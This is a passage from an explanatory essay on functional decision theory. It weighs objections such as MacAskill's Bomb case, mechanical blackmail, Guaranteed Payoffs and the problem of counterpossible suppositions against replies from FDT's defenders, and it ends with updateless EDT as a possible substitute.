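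This reply depends heavily on the word "predictably". If the player had bound herself in time, she would have influenced the prediction, but leaving the money once she sees the boxes can't influence it. To conclude that she should still leave the money, we also have to assume that a policy worth having can justify the acts it requires. Andreou's *Commitment and Resoluteness in Rational Choice* surveys arguments of this kind, which start from the benefits of a way of deliberating rather than those of an act, and conclude that it is rational to act as that way of deliberating requires, even against one's present preferences.

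Yudkowsky and Soares think the argument gets its force from the fact that FDT agents do better, and they would probably endorse binding if people needed it to do well. Someone who doubts that getting richer shows a choice to be rational can therefore accept the second step without going further.

### Rational irrationality

Derek Parfit held that it can be rational to make oneself disposed to act irrationally. In his example, a man has good reason to become someone who ignores threats, but when another man threatens to blow them both up over a coconut, ignoring him is still irrational. Gauthier replied that the only standard for judging an act rational is whether it follows from the way of deliberating that serves the agent best. He later held that people need not keep commitments that had left them worse off than if they had made none.

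In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (2019), the philosopher William MacAskill explains that Parfit's view is consistent because it calls the disposition rational and the act irrational, and these are two different things. He draws a similar distinction in chess, where the standard of success is checkmate but players rely on rules such as not bringing the queen out too early. The rule is a good one, but a player who can give checkmate on the fourth move by breaking it should do so.

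In his reply to MacAskill, Demski argues that separating these levels clarifies the argument from precommitment without answering it. In his view, the best decision procedures should follow the best policies, and the best policies should take the best acts. CDT and EDT fail this requirement because they would often choose to hand later decisions over to a different procedure. Parfit would say that nothing guarantees that these levels will agree. Whether such agreement is worth having depends partly on which acts the best policies require.

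### A letter sent by mistake

Some of these acts are very expensive. Refusing to pay the blackmailer described earlier costs the victim $1,000,000, when a payment of $1,000 would stop her program. She runs the program only on people she expects to pay. Yudkowsky and Soares call the case *mechanical blackmail* because she can't stop the program herself once it is running. Refusing is therefore no use as a bargaining tactic.

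Let *e* be the chance that she mistakes someone who would refuse for someone who would pay, and assume that she always recognises people who would pay. The average losses are

- pay: $1,000;
- refuse: *e* × $1,000,000.

Refusing is the better policy whenever *e* is below 0.1%. Yudkowsky and Soares write that an FDT agent would pay if the error rate were 0.011%, but this appears to be a slip for 0.11%. Refusing would cost only $110 on average at 0.011%, and $1,100 at 0.11%.

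Suppose the rate is 0.09% and an FDT agent receives the letter. She is going to refuse, so she can infer that the blackmailer has misjudged her. The program is already running, and only paying will stop it. Yudkowsky and Soares say she should still refuse, because "it's advantageous to be the kind of agent that makes such decisions".

The advantage of refusing averages $100 per person. Out of every 10,000 people who would refuse, 9,991 never hear from the blackmailer and save $1,000 each. The other nine get the letter and lose $1,000,000 each. In *On Functional Decision Theory*, Schwarz objects on behalf of people like these nine: "Not being blackmailed isn't on the table." He calls it insane to refuse in his version, where the victim can escape ruin by paying $1 and is sure she will never be in a similar situation again, so refusing can't deter anybody.

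FDT's advice also depends oddly on the blackmailer's error rate. Suppose two victims receive identical letters, one from a blackmailer who errs 0.09% of the time and the other from one who errs 0.11%. Under FDT, the first should lose a million dollars and the second should pay $1,000. Any rule that compares expected values has a threshold, but this one depends on how likely the letter was to arrive, which makes no difference to what either victim can lose now that she has it.

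### MacAskill's bomb

MacAskill describes a case in which the known harm is much worse. In *Bomb*, an agent must take one of two open boxes. Taking the right-hand box costs $100. Taking the left-hand box is free, but she can see a bomb in it that will burn her slowly to death if she takes that box. A predictor, now long dead, simulated her to find out which box she would take. It put the bomb in the left-hand box if it predicted that she would take the right-hand one, and otherwise put nothing there. It made one mistake in every trillion trillion predictions. A note from the predictor says that it predicted she would take the right-hand box. She is the last person in the universe and knows that nobody will ever predict her again.

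CDT and EDT recommend paying the $100. According to MacAskill, FDT recommends taking the box with the bomb.

A commenter on the *Critique* points out that the description doesn't say what the simulated agent saw. If she saw an empty left box, the best policy is to go left when the box is empty and right when it contains a bomb. Someone with this policy would almost always find the box empty, and would pay $100 on the rare occasions when the predictor made a mistake. FDT would then recommend going right on seeing the bomb too. So the case is a problem for FDT only if the predictor worked out what the agent would do on seeing the bomb.

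Assume that it did. If her policy is to go right, the predictor almost always foresees this and plants the bomb, and she pays $100. If her policy is to go left even when she sees a bomb, the predictor almost always leaves the box empty and she pays nothing, but once in 10²⁴ times it wrongly plants the bomb and she dies.

Let *D* be what avoiding this death is worth to her in dollars. The policy of going left has an expected cost of *D* ÷ 10²⁴, so it is better in advance unless

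*D* > $100 × 10²⁴ = $10²⁶.

If her life is worth $1,000,000, as the hitchhiker's was, the expected cost is a quintillionth of a dollar. If eight billion people each faced the choice once a day and all had the policy of going left, one of them would find a bomb about every 340 billion years. People accept far larger risks of burning to death when they drive to a cheaper shop. She could not accept even a tiny extra risk to save money if, as someone might object, no amount of money could compensate her for such a death.

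The agent can still see that going left will certainly kill her and going right will cost her $100.

A real person in her position should suspect that somebody had misled her about the predictor. Suppose she began with some small credence that the predictor was a fraud who planted the bomb whenever a coin landed heads. If her life is worth $1,000,000 and that credence was above about 1 in 5,000, going right when she sees a bomb is the better policy. Real followers of FDT would therefore usually have a good reason to go right. MacAskill's agent doesn't have this reason, because in his story she is certain that the predictor is genuine.

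### Guaranteed Payoffs

MacAskill thinks that FDT's advice violates a basic constraint on rational choice, which he calls *Guaranteed Payoffs*. Under this principle, an agent who is certain which state the world is in and what each act will get her should choose the act with the highest utility. She has no uncertainty, so she doesn't need to calculate expected utility. Some people hold that nobody should be completely certain of an empirical fact. MacAskill replies that facts in an agent's evidence may be an exception, and that a similar principle could cover near-certainty.

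CDT and EDT satisfy the principle because an agent following either theory takes account of everything she has observed before comparing her acts. The updateful version of FDT also satisfies it. FDT itself, UDT and updateless EDT violate it, and Meacham's rule does too if the agent's initial credences leave open what she will see. Updateless CDT violates it in the hitchhiker case, where it recommends paying in the city. In *Bomb*, its recommendation depends on whether the predictor examined the agent herself or made the forecast before she was born. Gauthier's hitchhiker also violates the principle if she keeps a sincere promise to pay, though under his later test an agent would not have to keep a promise to take the bomb.

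The principle therefore doesn't divide one-boxers from two-boxers. An evidentialist obeys Guaranteed Payoffs both when she can't see the million and takes one box, and when she can see it and takes two. One commenter on the *Critique* objects that the principle assumes CDT, but this can't be quite right if EDT satisfies it too. The principle does assume that once an agent knows what each act will get her, it no longer matters how likely she was to end up in this situation, and updateless theorists reject that assumption.

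Demski says that some version of FDT could accept the principle if it applied only to agents who had been certain from the start. The agent in *Bomb* had not been certain, since the predictor might have left the box empty. If the story had no predictor and she just had to choose between burning to death and paying $100, FDT would recommend paying. CDT and EDT would treat the two stories as the same decision problem, while FDT would treat them as very different ones.

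### Two replies from the defenders

Defenders of FDT point out that people who would go left almost never see a bomb. Demski compares MacAskill's objection to complaining about a good gambling strategy after an unlucky roll. Another commenter, who works at the same institute as Yudkowsky and Soares, compares the objection to calling people morons for boarding a plane that later crashed.

They are right that a good decision can turn out badly. But the gambler and the passengers can no longer do anything about the outcome, whereas the agent in *Bomb* can still save her life for $100. A closer comparison would be a passenger on a failing plane who has a parachute, and whose ticket was $100 cheaper because the airline predicted that she wouldn't use it. If the airline's predictions were good enough and crashes were rare enough, an updateless theory would recommend that she stay in her seat.

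The other reply is that Guaranteed Payoffs leads to bad choices in other cases. Several commenters mention the hitchhiker, who knows once she is in the city that paying will only make her $1,000 poorer. Most people think she should pay, so they already seem to reject the principle.

The commenter from the institute also describes a bet on a fair coin. The agent wins $2 if she calls it correctly and owes $1 if she doesn't, but nothing forces either side to pay. The other party is a good predictor who will pay only if it expects that she would have paid if she had lost. If both sides honour the bet, it is worth 0.5 × $2 − 0.5 × $1 = $0.50 to her. If she obeys Guaranteed Payoffs, she will not pay when she loses, so she can't collect when she wins. Another commenter gives the example of nuclear deterrence, where a country that would see no point in retaliating after an attack may be unable to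 deter one.

A causal theorist can advise the country to make retaliation automatic and the bettor to leave her dollar with a third party, but has to accept that they will do badly if they can't arrange this in time. A hitchhiker who minds breaking her word enough gets more utility from paying, so the hitchhiker's case counts against Guaranteed Payoffs only for someone who thinks that even a completely selfish hitchhiker should pay.

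### Is the bomb just more vivid?

One commenter suspects that people's reaction to *Bomb* reflects a general weakness in human judgement. The commenter thinks most people wouldn't press a button that gave them $100 and a one in 10²⁴ chance of burning to death, even though no predictor is involved. This suggests that the reaction to *Bomb* may have little to do with FDT.

We can test this by making the change that the commenter proposes, which is to replace the bomb with a $1,000 fine and raise the error rate. If the predictor is wrong 1% of the time, the policies have these expected costs:

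- Go left even on seeing the fine: 0.01 × $1,000 = $10.
- Go right on seeing the fine: 0.99 × $100 = $99.

Going left is the better policy by $89. But if the agent sees the fine in the left box, FDT's advice to pay $1,000 when she could pay $100 still seems foolish, though less shocking than it does with the fire.

*Bomb* also differs from the hitchhiker's case in a way that has nothing to do with vividness:

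| | What following the policy costs her now | What the policy has gained her | How often people with the policy face this choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hitchhiker in the city | $1,000 | Her life | 99% |
| Two full boxes | $1,000 | $1,000,000 | 99% |
| Blackmail letter | $999,000 | Nothing | 0.09% |
| Fine in the left box | $900 | Nothing | 1% |
| Bomb in the left box | Her life, less $100 | Nothing | 1 in 10²⁴ |

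The hitchhiker's policy has worked, so she can think of the fare as the price of her rescue. The agent who sees the bomb gains nothing by dying for her policy, because it has already failed. Someone who has lost the toss in counterfactual mugging is in a similar position, though she loses far less.

An updateless theory gives this difference no special importance, because it counts a policy's gains even when they would have gone to a version of the agent whom the policy doesn't harm. But people who would pay the driver and refuse to burn may think that an agent should make sacrifices for a policy only when she has benefited from it, so they aren't necessarily inconsistent or squeamish. Gauthier's later view is close to this.

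This doesn't explain why many of the same people would take both full boxes, since the player there has benefited from her policy too.

### Keeping commitments to a past self

In July 2026, Schmied proposed reading FDT and similar theories as accounts of how to keep commitments to one's past self, rather than of which acts are rational. Both sides agree that binding oneself in advance is sometimes a good idea. Schmied therefore suggests that an agent should make a "great commitment" now, once and for all, to do whatever it would have been good to have precommitted to. She will then act much as FDT recommends. If she later faces the bomb, she can go left out of loyalty to her past self, without having to believe that dying is the rational choice.

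In a comment on Schmied's proposal, the philosopher Kenny Easwaran also separates two questions. He thinks that CDT correctly identifies the rational act and FDT the rational decision algorithm, and that Newcomb's problem shows that the rational algorithm doesn't always produce the rational act. He compares this to the conflict between judging each act by its consequences and judging the rules people follow. On this view, the two theories are compatible. But Schmied replied that FDT's defenders also claim that the act FDT recommends is correct, and that he agrees with them. Another reader thought this was the only philosophically interesting claim FDT's defenders had made.

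The effect of the great commitment on the person who makes it also matters. If it makes her unable to go right, or so ashamed of going right that she would rather die, it works like the lawyer's contract and a causal theorist has no objection. If it leaves her free to choose, she can look at the bomb and ask why she should do what it would have been good to be bound to do. This is again the third step of the argument from precommitment. Schmied's proposal therefore moves the dispute to whether a past commitment gives someone a reason to keep it even when doing so will do her no good.

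Whether people can make such a commitment is also unclear. Kavka's puzzle suggests that nobody can form an intention just because having it would benefit them. Schmied thinks that making the great commitment might be easy, because it only takes a moment of understanding. Some of his readers doubted that they would keep it. One reader would give up a few hundred dollars for a past self but would not burn to death, and a good predictor would know this. Schmied reassures people who worry about committing to something crazy that they could later decide they had never meant that. But an agent who can reinterpret her commitment when keeping it would harm her hasn't bound herself to much.

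Yudkowsky objected in another comment that a CDT agent who makes a grand commitment becomes Son-of-CDT, not an FDT agent, because she has reason to commit herself only where this can still influence a prediction. Schmied answers that nobody has yet predicted people closely enough for this to matter. That may be true of ordinary life, but the predictor in *Bomb* is long dead. If it simulated the agent before she made her commitment, CDT would have given her no reason to make the commitment cover this case, while FDT would still recommend going left. The readings also differ about a player who never made a commitment. Under FDT, she should leave the $1,000 she can see, but if the only reason to leave it is loyalty to her past self, she can take it.

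Schmied doesn't think talk of commitment settles everything. He introduces a series of posts, *Decision theory and metaphysics*, by saying that the full vision behind these theories makes no sense without metaphysical commitments, which he then defends. One metaphysical question that bears on *Bomb* is whether the other possible outcomes are real. A reader pointed out that in a multiverse like Tegmark's, the versions of the agent who found the left box empty exist. If there are 10²⁴ of them for each one who finds a bomb, they have saved $10²⁶ between them. An agent who cares about all of them equally may think the policy was worth one death. A causal theorist would still advise her to pay the $100, because the others will keep their money whatever she does now.

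## Whether the consequences of a different output are well defined

Some critics who find FDT's advice about the bomb appalling also doubt that FDT gives advice at all. Under both FDT and Dai's algorithmic form of UDT, an agent compares what would happen if her decision procedure returned different outputs. But a fixed procedure with fixed inputs can return only one output, so at least one side of every comparison supposes something that could not have been true. Both theories need an account of what would follow from that supposition.

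### Supposing a false sum

Suppose the player's decision procedure is a program that returns 1 for taking one box and 2 for taking both, and that it returns 1 on her current inputs. That it returns 1 on those inputs is as much a mathematical fact as 6288 + 1048 = 7336. A program that returned 2 on the same inputs would be a different program, so a conditional that begins "if this program returned 2" is a counterpossible, a conditional whose antecedent is impossible.

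In standard logic, anything follows from a contradiction. The player can prove that the program returns 1 by working through its steps. If it also returned 2, then 1 would equal 2. Subtracting 1 gives 0 = 1, and multiplying by a million gives 0 = 1,000,000, so an empty box contains a million dollars. In *On Functional Decision Theory*, Schwarz notes that mathematicians reason like this whenever they refute a claim by deriving a contradiction from it. An FDT agent who did the same would conclude that if her procedure returned "both boxes", the closed box would be empty, but also that it would be full and that it would contain a round square.

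People usually make sense of "what if" by considering the possible world most like ours in which the supposition is true. But a mathematical function gives the same output for a given input in every possible world. In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, MacAskill tries to imagine the nearest *impossible* world in which 6288 + 1048 isn't 7336. Since the laws of nature depend on mathematics, he ends up imagining a world without atoms, where nothing has any value, rather than a world like ours except for the number on a calculator.

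Schwarz wonders why FDT needs an impossible supposition. The player could suppose instead that she is the kind of agent who takes one box here, which might be true or false. This would probably be enough in Newcomb's problem, where the predictor has examined her, but it seems not to be enough against a twin. If she had been a different kind of agent, her twin might have stayed as he was, which is why updateless CDT recommends defecting. Yudkowsky and Soares want a single supposition to change both players, so they make it about the function that both compute.

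### What else would be different

Schwarz doubts that credences revised in this way would still be probabilities. The player would presumably remain certain of basic arithmetic, which entails that her program returns 1, so the probability axioms require her to be certain of that output. But she is also certain that the program returns 2, because she is supposing that it does. Her credences in these two incompatible outputs then add up to 2, when the axioms allow a total of at most 1. She could avoid this by giving up some of her arithmetic, but she has no rule for choosing which part.

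Breaking the axioms is not unusual in itself. Someone who hasn't yet multiplied 678 by 987 may have a credence of one half that the answer is 669,186. That answer is correct, so the axioms require a credence of 1. She can correct her credence by doing the multiplication, but an FDT agent has to keep reasoning from her supposition after she knows that it is false.

Schwarz also points out that we understand suppositions best when they concern a particular event at a particular time. We can suppose that Germany had nuclear weapons in 1944 by keeping history unchanged until shortly before then and changing as little as possible afterwards. A supposition about what FDT returns for a given problem has no date or place, because it covers every occasion on which anybody runs FDT on that problem, including when the father in Schwarz's *Procreation* case decided whether to have children. According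 to Schwarz, there are no good models for supposing such general claims, even when the claims are possible.

His remaining worry is whether FDT's outputs in other problems stay the same when we imagine it returning a different output in one problem. If they don't, FDT will sometimes recommend an act because of the advantages of a different act in a different problem.

*FDT and the sacrificial volunteer's dilemma* (loops, 2026) shows how much can depend on the answer. A thousand agents run the same deterministic procedure and can't communicate. Each may pay $1 to volunteer. If anybody volunteers, everyone who didn't gets $1,000,000, and volunteers get nothing. When all the agents observe the same things, either they all volunteer or none does, so none should. But if each agent sees her own serial number, from 1 to 1,000, their inputs differ, so their outputs can differ too.

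loops isn't sure what FDT recommends here if the agent evaluates one output at a time, but suspects that nobody would volunteer. The calculation for agent number 7 shows the difficulty. FDT's formula has her set aside her own number while she works out what an output is worth, so she treats herself as equally likely to be any of the thousand. If everyone else's output is "refrain", the values are:

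| Output for number 7 | The other outputs stay the same | All the outputs change together |
|---|---|---|
| Refrain | $0 | $0 |
| Volunteer | About $999,000 | −$1 |

An agent should volunteer if the other agents' outputs stay the same, and refrain if they change with hers. If all the agents hold the others' outputs fixed at "refrain", they all volunteer and each loses a dollar.

An agent who chooses a whole policy avoids the question by setting all thousand outputs at once. The best policies assign "volunteer" to exactly one number. There are a thousand such policies, and loops notes that the FDT paper gives no rule for choosing among them. Choosing a whole policy doesn't answer Schwarz when the outputs belong to quite different problems, unless the policy covers everything the agent will ever decide.

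### The dispute over Joyce's theorem

Yudkowsky and Soares claim that Joyce's representation theorem carries over to FDT if "supposing that she performs the act" becomes "supposing that FDT returns the act". Schwarz doubts this for two reasons. Joyce's theorem assumes that an agent's credences under a supposition obey the probability axioms, which may not hold if the supposition is impossible. It also assumes that, under the supposition of an act, the agent is certain that she performs it.

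FDT breaks the latter assumption in the blackmail case. To evaluate refusing, the victim supposes that her procedure returns "refuse". But then the blackmailer would probably never have written, and she would have no demand to refuse.

That problem looks repairable. If the agent's options are outputs rather than acts, then supposing an output makes her certain of that output, whether or not she ever has to act on it. But the repaired theorem would still need credences that obey the axioms. Schwarz regards a representation theorem as optional, so its absence doesn't refute FDT. Without one, though, FDT lacks a kind of support that CDT and EDT both have, and it remains unclear which of CDT's constraints on preference a follower of FDT rejects.

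### When two systems run the same procedure

Even with a theory of impossible suppositions, the agent would still need to know which other systems compute the same function as her procedure. MacAskill doubts that there is always a fact about which function a physical system implements.

MacAskill compares two calculators. One is ordinary. The other, from a foreign country, shows a minus sign wherever the ordinary one shows none, and none wherever the ordinary one shows one. When someone uses it to add 6288 and 1048, it displays −7336. If the minus sign means the same there as it does here, the foreign calculator adds the numbers and then reverses the sign of the answer, which is a different algorithm. If people there use the sign for positive numbers, it runs the same algorithm in a different notation. He thinks no deeper fact decides between these descriptions. If so, even when a predictor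 simulates the player, whether it has run her procedure depends on how we choose to interpret the simulation.

The blogger Bentham's Bulldog repeated this objection in the first half of 2026, in the essay *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong*. The blogger adds that a realistic predictor would use a program only roughly like the player's, and asks what that program would return if the player's returned an output it cannot return. The essay's most general complaint is that in almost every case FDT gives no definite recommendation until someone answers such questions.

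The calculator example by itself seems to be a weak objection to FDT. Whatever the minus sign means, anyone who knows what one calculator displays can work out what the other displays. An FDT agent needs to know how the predictor's output would vary with hers, and a change of notation doesn't affect that. A reader of the essay draws a similar conclusion from David Chalmers's account of when physical systems implement a computation. On that account, the two calculators run the same algorithm with different labels.

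The greater difficulty is that there are too many ways to relabel a physical process. MacAskill points out that, on most accounts of computation, a physical process runs many algorithms at once. If part of the US economy happened to match FDT's algorithm, imagining a different output from the algorithm would mean imagining a different economy, even though the economy has nothing to do with the boxes.

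*Pragmatic FDT and predictors as game theory*, a reply to the essay, tries to avoid this by changing what the agent looks for. The agent starts with the act that CDT recommends, then searches for processes that match her own decision-making under some relabelling. She works out which policy would be best if setting her output also set theirs, weights the result by her credence that the match is real, and abandons the CDT act only if she expects to do better. Two copies of the same code on different machines would count as a match. So might two sorting programs that work differently but always produce the same list, or two programs whose answers matched on every input tried in a determined search for a mismatch. Nobody has found a usable match between an agent's decision-making and the US economy.

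This gives the agent a procedure, but "her credence that the match is real" still assumes that real matches differ from coincidences. The proposal excludes a gene that matches people's choices 99.9% of the time, because we have never seen the gene change with the decision. Its suggested test for whether a predictor tracks decisions or merely a gene is a randomised trial. An experimenter could, for example, alter some programs' code before the predictor examined them and see whether the forecasts changed. But this is an ordinary causal test, and nobody could perform it on a predictor who made the forecast before the player was born. In that case, the agent would have to rely on what she knew about the predictor's method.

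### Predictors who go by crude signs

A predictor doesn't need anything like the player's algorithm. In MacAskill's examples, it relies on the tendency of Scots to take one box and the English to take two, or on how the player has acted before, or it paints a box in her favourite colour to influence her choice. FDT apparently treats these links as mere correlations and recommends taking both boxes. A predictor only needs to be slightly better than chance to create a Newcomb problem, so MacAskill thinks that FDT recommends two-boxing in the great majority of them. Demski suggested that FDT's defenders could accept this. MacAskill answers that FDT would then lose much of its motivation, because the appeal of one-boxing never seemed to depend on how the predictor worked.

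The example of the Scots is weaker than it looks. A player who knows that she is Scottish knows everything the predictor bases its forecast on. Taking both boxes would give her no new evidence about the forecast, so EDT recommends taking both as well. *Pragmatic FDT* adds that a Scot who takes one box is treating the predictor as cleverer than it is. The objection works only if the predictor relies on a sign that the player can't observe in herself, such as a hidden gene or an unnoticed trait of character.

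Predictions based on character traits are especially awkward for FDT. In the most realistic version of Newcomb's problem, a friend guesses from the player's manner that she will take one box. The traits behind her manner also shape how she makes decisions. FDT's advice depends on whether the friend would have guessed differently if her decision procedure had returned "both boxes". *Pragmatic FDT* suggests that she should usually take both boxes against a shrewd human judge. With the usual prizes, though, one-boxing is better if the different output would have lowered the chance of a full box by more than 0.1 percentage points. FDT gives her no way to estimate this reduction.

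MacAskill also describes a series of cases. In the first, a physical condition inclines people to take one box and also causes the opaque box to be full, without anyone's involvement. FDT recommends taking two boxes. In the last, someone examines the condition, infers what the player will do, and fills the opaque box if the player will take only that one. Here FDT presumably recommends taking one box. The intermediate cases replace this predictor with agents who understand less and less of what they are doing, so at some point a tiny change in the predictor must change FDT's recommendation.

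Every theory that compares expected values has such switching points. EDT's recommendation changes when the predictor's accuracy passes 50.05%, but at that point the two options are worth almost the same. Under FDT, if the predictor either runs the player's procedure or doesn't, with nothing in between, one-boxing might go from $1,000 worse to $979,000 better in a single step. FDT's defenders can avoid the jump by saying that dependence comes in degrees, but then they need a way to measure the degrees. *Pragmatic FDT* accepts the switches and adds that a player clever enough to tell whether she is inside the predictor's simulation should switch too, taking one box inside it and both boxes outside.

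Bentham's Bulldog compares two predictors who always make the same forecast. One checks for a gene that matches people's choices 99.9% of the time. The other simulates the player and is wrong in exactly the same cases. FDT seems to recommend taking two boxes with the gene test and one with the simulation, yet it is hard to see why the player should care which method the predictor used.

FDT's defenders can reply that a simulation isn't tracking the player's procedure if it follows the gene even when she departs from it, so she should take both boxes in either case. If the simulation tracks her procedure, a different output would have made the two methods disagree, even though they never actually have. CDT relies on a similar distinction. Suppose that everyone who presses a button has a particular gene and nobody else does. A test for pressing and a test for the gene will always agree, but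 CDT gives the agent a reason to press only if the prize depends on pressing. So a causal theorist can't object in general to treating two tests differently when they always agree.

### Reasoning about unproved mathematics

One defence of counterpossibles is that people already reason sensibly about false mathematics. Cryptographers often check whether a large number is prime by running several rounds of a test, each of which a non-prime passes at most a quarter of the time. If a number passes ten rounds, they reason that if it were not prime, it would have had less than one chance in a million of doing so, and conclude that it is almost certainly prime. If it is prime, they have supposed something impossible, but nobody thinks that they could therefore have inferred anything they liked.

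The cryptographers, however, don't know beforehand whether the number is prime. They use an ordinary conditional credence, the probability of the result given that the number isn't prime. An FDT agent who hasn't finished deliberating could likewise ask how likely the box is to be full given that her procedure returns "both boxes". But this is evidential reasoning applied to a mathematical fact, whereas FDT is supposed to have her intervene on the output, even when she already knows what it is.

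Defenders can also say that causal theorists depend on models from outside their theory. A CDT agent needs a causal graph or a set of dependency hypotheses before she can calculate anything, and philosophers still disagree about what makes one possible world closer than another. Yudkowsky and Soares object that CDT has the player suppose something impossible, that her act changes while her decision function stays the same. Schwarz, quoted by Bentham's Bulldog, replies that if the player took one box, her decision function would have returned one box. He says the formulations of CDT by Lewis, Joyce and Skyrms don't require anything impossible.

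CDT does have trouble when the past and the laws of nature determine the agent's act, as in Ahmed's bets, but a small breach of those laws is at least logically possible. Investigators can also discover many causal links by changing one thing and seeing what else changes. They cannot make 6288 + 1048 equal 7337 and see what happens to the calculators. Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge this difference and call inferring subjunctive dependence from observation perhaps the largest open problem for FDT.

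### Agents that search for proofs

Researchers have tried to make the problem precise by treating the agent as a program that can read its own code and reason about it in a formal system. To evaluate an act, the program looks for a proof of a statement of the form "if I do this, I will get that much". The "if" is the ordinary one used in mathematics, so the method needs no theory of nearby possible worlds. This is a problem because a mathematical statement of this form is true whenever its "if" part is false.

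In what people call the five-and-ten problem, a program can take $5 or $10. It searches for a proof that taking $5 leads to more money than taking $10. If it finds one, it takes the $5, and otherwise it takes the $10. Let *S* be the statement "If I take the $5, I get $5, and if I take the $10, I get nothing". The program's formal system can then reason as follows:

1. Suppose the program finds a proof of *S*.
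2. Then it takes the $5 and gets $5, so the first half of *S* is true.
3. It doesn't take the $10, so the second half is true as well, because its "if" part is false.
4. So if the program finds a proof of *S*, *S* is true.

In 1955, Martin Löb published a proof that, roughly, a system that can prove "if *S* has a proof, then *S* is true" can also prove *S*. A program that searches for long enough will therefore find a proof of *S* and take the $5. Researchers call this a *spurious proof*. Every line is correct, but the proof misleads the program, which uses *S* to judge what would happen if it took the $10, even though *S* is true only because it won't.

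A common remedy is to have the program first search for a proof that it won't perform some act and, if it finds one, perform that act. The program can easily prove that taking the $10 gets $10. If it also found a proof of *S*, it could prove that it doesn't take the $10. It would then take the $10, and its formal system would have proved something false. So if the system is sound, the program can't find a proof of *S*. The remedy works by keeping the program from proving what it will do. It doesn't specify what would have followed from a different output when an agent does know her output.

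Löb's theorem can also help programs cooperate. *Pragmatic FDT* recounts that Tennenholtz (2004) let programs read each other's code before they played, and that cooperation at first required the two codes to be identical. Barasz and colleagues (2014) removed this requirement. Their simplest program cooperates if and only if it can prove that its opponent will. When two such programs play each other, a proof that both cooperate would make both cooperate. By Löb's theorem, such a proof therefore exists, so both cooperate. Critch (2019) extended the method to programs with limited resources. Because all these programs follow a fixed rule instead of comparing their options, they don't have to consider returning a different output, but they also don't show how an agent should compare her options.

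*Pragmatic FDT* also suggests that an agent should reason from a false supposition only as far as she can without reaching a contradiction. But it took only a few lines to get from "the program returns 2" to the contradiction that a box is empty and contains a million dollars. She therefore needs to know which inferences to avoid, as well as when to stop. Under the proposal, she sets her own output and the outputs she has found to match it, and leaves everything else unchanged. According to the paper, this would fail against a predictor who rewarded her for taking her second-best option.

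Some critics think the search is hopeless. jessicata (2026), in *A cat-belling problem for FDT*, considers formal systems, such as ordinary arithmetic, that can prove every true statement about what a given program returns. In such a system, supposing that the program returns something else contradicts a theorem. jessicata holds that the question of what would then be true is badly posed, and that nobody can adequately formalise FDT as Yudkowsky and Soares state it. The contradiction alone doesn't establish this, because another rule might give a useful answer where standard logic doesn't. After years of work, however, FDT's defenders have not agreed on such a rule.

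### Updateless EDT as a substitute

Since people can already reason about mathematics they haven't worked out, the obvious solution is for the agent to ask what she would expect if she *learned* that her procedure returns a certain output. Bentham's Bulldog objects that this turns FDT into updateless EDT. MacDermott and colleagues think updateless EDT is probably an adequate substitute for FDT, so they may not see this as a problem. In *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment*, Schmied separates the choice between EDT and CDT from whether to be updateless, and thinks the evidential version "just works".

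Updateless EDT makes several of the problems easier. An agent whose partner only resembles her needs only a credence that he will cooperate, given that her own rule is to cooperate. She doesn't have to decide whether they run the same procedure. A calculator's notation doesn't matter either. The guess of the friend who judges character matters exactly to the extent that the player's rule is evidence about it. The player can therefore take one box against a fairly crude predictor, as MacAskill thought a one-boxer should, and her expected gain doesn't jump when the predictor becomes slightly more sophisticated.

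The same feature brings back the smoking lesion problem. If having a rule of smoking is evidence that the agent has the lesion, updateless EDT can recommend not smoking. Bentham's Bulldog adds that the agent can't avoid this problem by counting only correlations between algorithms. In a modified case, an algorithm checks people for the lesion and harms those who have it, so the correlation she wants to ignore is now with an algorithm.

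How serious a problem this is depends on whether a person's rule would be evidence of a lesion. People who all follow updateless EDT with the same beliefs and aims adopt the same rule whether or not they have the lesion, so their rule is no evidence of it. The objection therefore requires a lesion that affects which rule a person adopts in a way that she can't detect. Given such a lesion and the stakes used earlier, updateless EDT recommends refraining if a rule of smoking raises the probability of the lesion by more than about 0.1 percentage points, and smoking otherwise. An evidentialist may be content with this, but someone who turned to FDT in order to one-box *and* smoke, however strong the evidence, will not be.

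Spohn's problem also returns, since an agent who is certain of her rule can't evaluate a different one. She can avoid this by evaluating rules from a prior on which she hasn't yet worked out what she will do. She then needs credences about mathematical claims she hasn't settled. These are hard to specify, but they don't require her to reason from something she knows to be impossible. Because the theory is updateless, it still recommends taking the box with the bomb.

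If MacDermott and colleagues are right, a one-boxer can get most of the benefits claimed for FDT without counterpossibles. She would still need them if she wanted to ignore her rule as evidence of a gene but give it full weight as evidence of a simulation.
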